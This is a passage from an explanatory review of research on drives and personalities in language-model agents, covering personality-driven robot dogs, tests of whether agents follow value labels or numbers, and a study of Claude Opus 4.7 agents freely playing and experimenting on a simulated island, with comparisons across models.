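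The weights also changed behaviour in sensible ways. As Zhang and colleagues moved weight from pleasure to stewardship in steps of 0.1, the agent gained more stewardship and less pleasure. An exhausted agent with a high weight on achievement slept before pursuing its goals.

### Five robot dogs

*PEPA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each of its robot dog's personalities in three sentences, without numbers. The dog can be lazy, playful, cautious, hard-working or curious. Once a day, a large language model reads the description and the robot's memories, sets goals for the next day and adjusts the reward function. A smaller model, trained on a language model's decisions, picks each action.

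The researchers put each personality in the same three situations ten times. The table shows how often it took the most relevant action.

| Personality | Rested at home with a high battery | Explored on command with a low battery | Gave affection when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Playful | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Cautious | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Working | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Curious | 4 | 8 | 10 |

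(The paper counts some actions together, such as thinking and exploring for the cautious robot.)

In the first situation, the personalities differ roughly as their names suggest, while in the third they hardly differ. In the second, the lazy robot set off to explore every time, more often than the playful or curious one. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' conclusion that it "consistently prioritizes resting and energy conservation". It may be because the robot's ultimate goal also called for a warm companion, so a request from its owner outweighed its laziness. With only ten trials, smaller differences such as 8 against 6 could easily be due to chance.

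The researchers also ran each personality for three days in a simulator, where an empty battery ended the day's run. All five robots ran out of battery on the first day. By the third, all lasted 24 hours and finished with at least 72% charge. Resting rose from 14.5% to 49.8% of the lazy robot's actions, while exploring fell from 29.2% to 17.1% of the playful robot's. Liu and colleagues interpret this as each robot acting more in line with its personality. It could equally be that all five learned to keep their batteries charged, since the playful robot became less adventurous.

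### The drive or the word?

In PEPA, the reward function is the language model's interpretation of the words that describe the drive, so the drive can't be separated from its description. If the model associates "lazy" with sofas and slow replies, the robot may acquire habits that nobody specified. The household agent has explicit weights, but its model also receives the names of the values and may act on its associations with pleasure-loving people rather than on the formula.

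Swapping the labels would help tell these explanations apart. A researcher could rename pleasure "value 3" while keeping the weights and the effects of every action the same. If the agent's behaviour didn't change, it would be following the numbers. If the researcher instead renamed stewardship "pleasure" and the agent began playing games, it would be following the word. For the city residents, the researcher could put a hunger of 0.9 in the prompt while keeping the program's own figure at 0.1. None of these studies reports such a test.

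Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, compared the effects of motivational wording and actual resources over 240 runs, in which two language models worked on 60 personal-assistant tasks. Motivational wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Changing the resources a model could use raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Wording may still affect behaviour in other ways, since Su measured how well the models did a given task, whereas "lazy" and "playful" are meant to affect which activity an agent chooses.

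A need level can also have consequences that don't depend on how a model interprets it. A robot with an empty battery stops regardless of its prompt. A clearer test of a drive would give an agent an invented need with a meaningless name and limit what the agent could do when that need's level was low. The agent would then have to learn from experience why the need mattered.

### Thirty hours on an island

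*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, MIT, October 2026) reports on 13 agents that had no need levels or task. Each spent 30 hours alone on its own copy of a simulated island. The agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and were named Eko. The island had raised platforms, a tall column called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent received text descriptions of its surroundings and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. Every hour, the program restored the island and cleared the agent's context, so only the files the agent had written carried over.

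The agents built towers, climbed, laid out constellations in cubes and invented versions of basketball and bowling. One threw the ring into the sea, then made a heart out of cubes as a memorial to it. Agents also ran experiments. One noticed that a block thrown in mid-jump went unusually high, suspected that the block inherited the thrower's speed, and correctly predicted that throwing while falling would have the opposite effect. Six agents discovered the mid-jump throw. The researchers hadn't known it was possible, because an AI coding assistant that helped build the simulator had written the line of code responsible.

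Cloos and colleagues then gave the agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 agents that had never seen the island.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | Fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two, at most 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two, at most 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
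| Build the tallest tower | Similar overall, but two reached only 4 blocks | All reached more than 4 blocks |

The model's weights never changed, so the advantage must have come from the files. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by editing the files. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard creates more cubes. After the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's files, it built two towers on average instead of six, and its other scores did not change significantly. After they deleted the mid-jump throw from another agent's files, that agent took 19 minutes instead of one to get a block onto the Spire.

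The files could also make an agent perform worse. One agent had recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this claim.

These comparisons show that 30 hours of experience helped, but not that play was a good way to get it. The fresh agents had no experience of the island. Agents that had spent the same time practising set tasks, or writing a manual for the island, might have done as well or better.

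### What the instructions encouraged

The agents had no task, but a file describing their character included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." It also described them as loving exploration and learning. The model often ended its turn, and whenever an agent stopped, it received the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Before the researchers introduced the hourly resets, agents also became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

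To check how much the character file contributed, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without it and with a much shorter prompt. They found no clear difference in the range of activities. These agents still received the automatic messages and the instructions for keeping notes. The instructions to label each claim as verified or as a hypothesis, and to note what would confirm or refute a hypothesis, may have prompted some of the experiments.

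The 13 agents also developed different habits, although they began with the same instructions on identical islands. Eight climbed the Spire. Agent 12 never reached a raised platform and spent most of its time making pictures out of cubes, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. It wrote in its notes that jumping was useless for climbing, marked this as "verified", and advised against trying. As in the hot stove effect described in the previous section, an early failure ended the search for a better result, here through a written note. The habit lasted into the later tasks, but it might have disappeared if someone had deleted the note.

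The agents met some of the conditions Amayuelas and colleagues set for curiosity. They made predictions, tested them and kept the results after their context was cleared. It is less clear that they chose actions for what they would learn from them. Amayuelas and colleagues propose testing this by removing the reward for learning and seeing whether an agent stops preferring informative actions, but these agents have no separate reward for learning to remove.

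The choice of model made more difference than the character file. Five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the same file and the same island but did far less than those running on Claude Opus 4.7. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported laying out a pattern. Telling a model that it is curious was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this behaviour. The way Opus 4.7 was built or trained probably favoured it, so a model may have a drive that its prompt doesn't mention.
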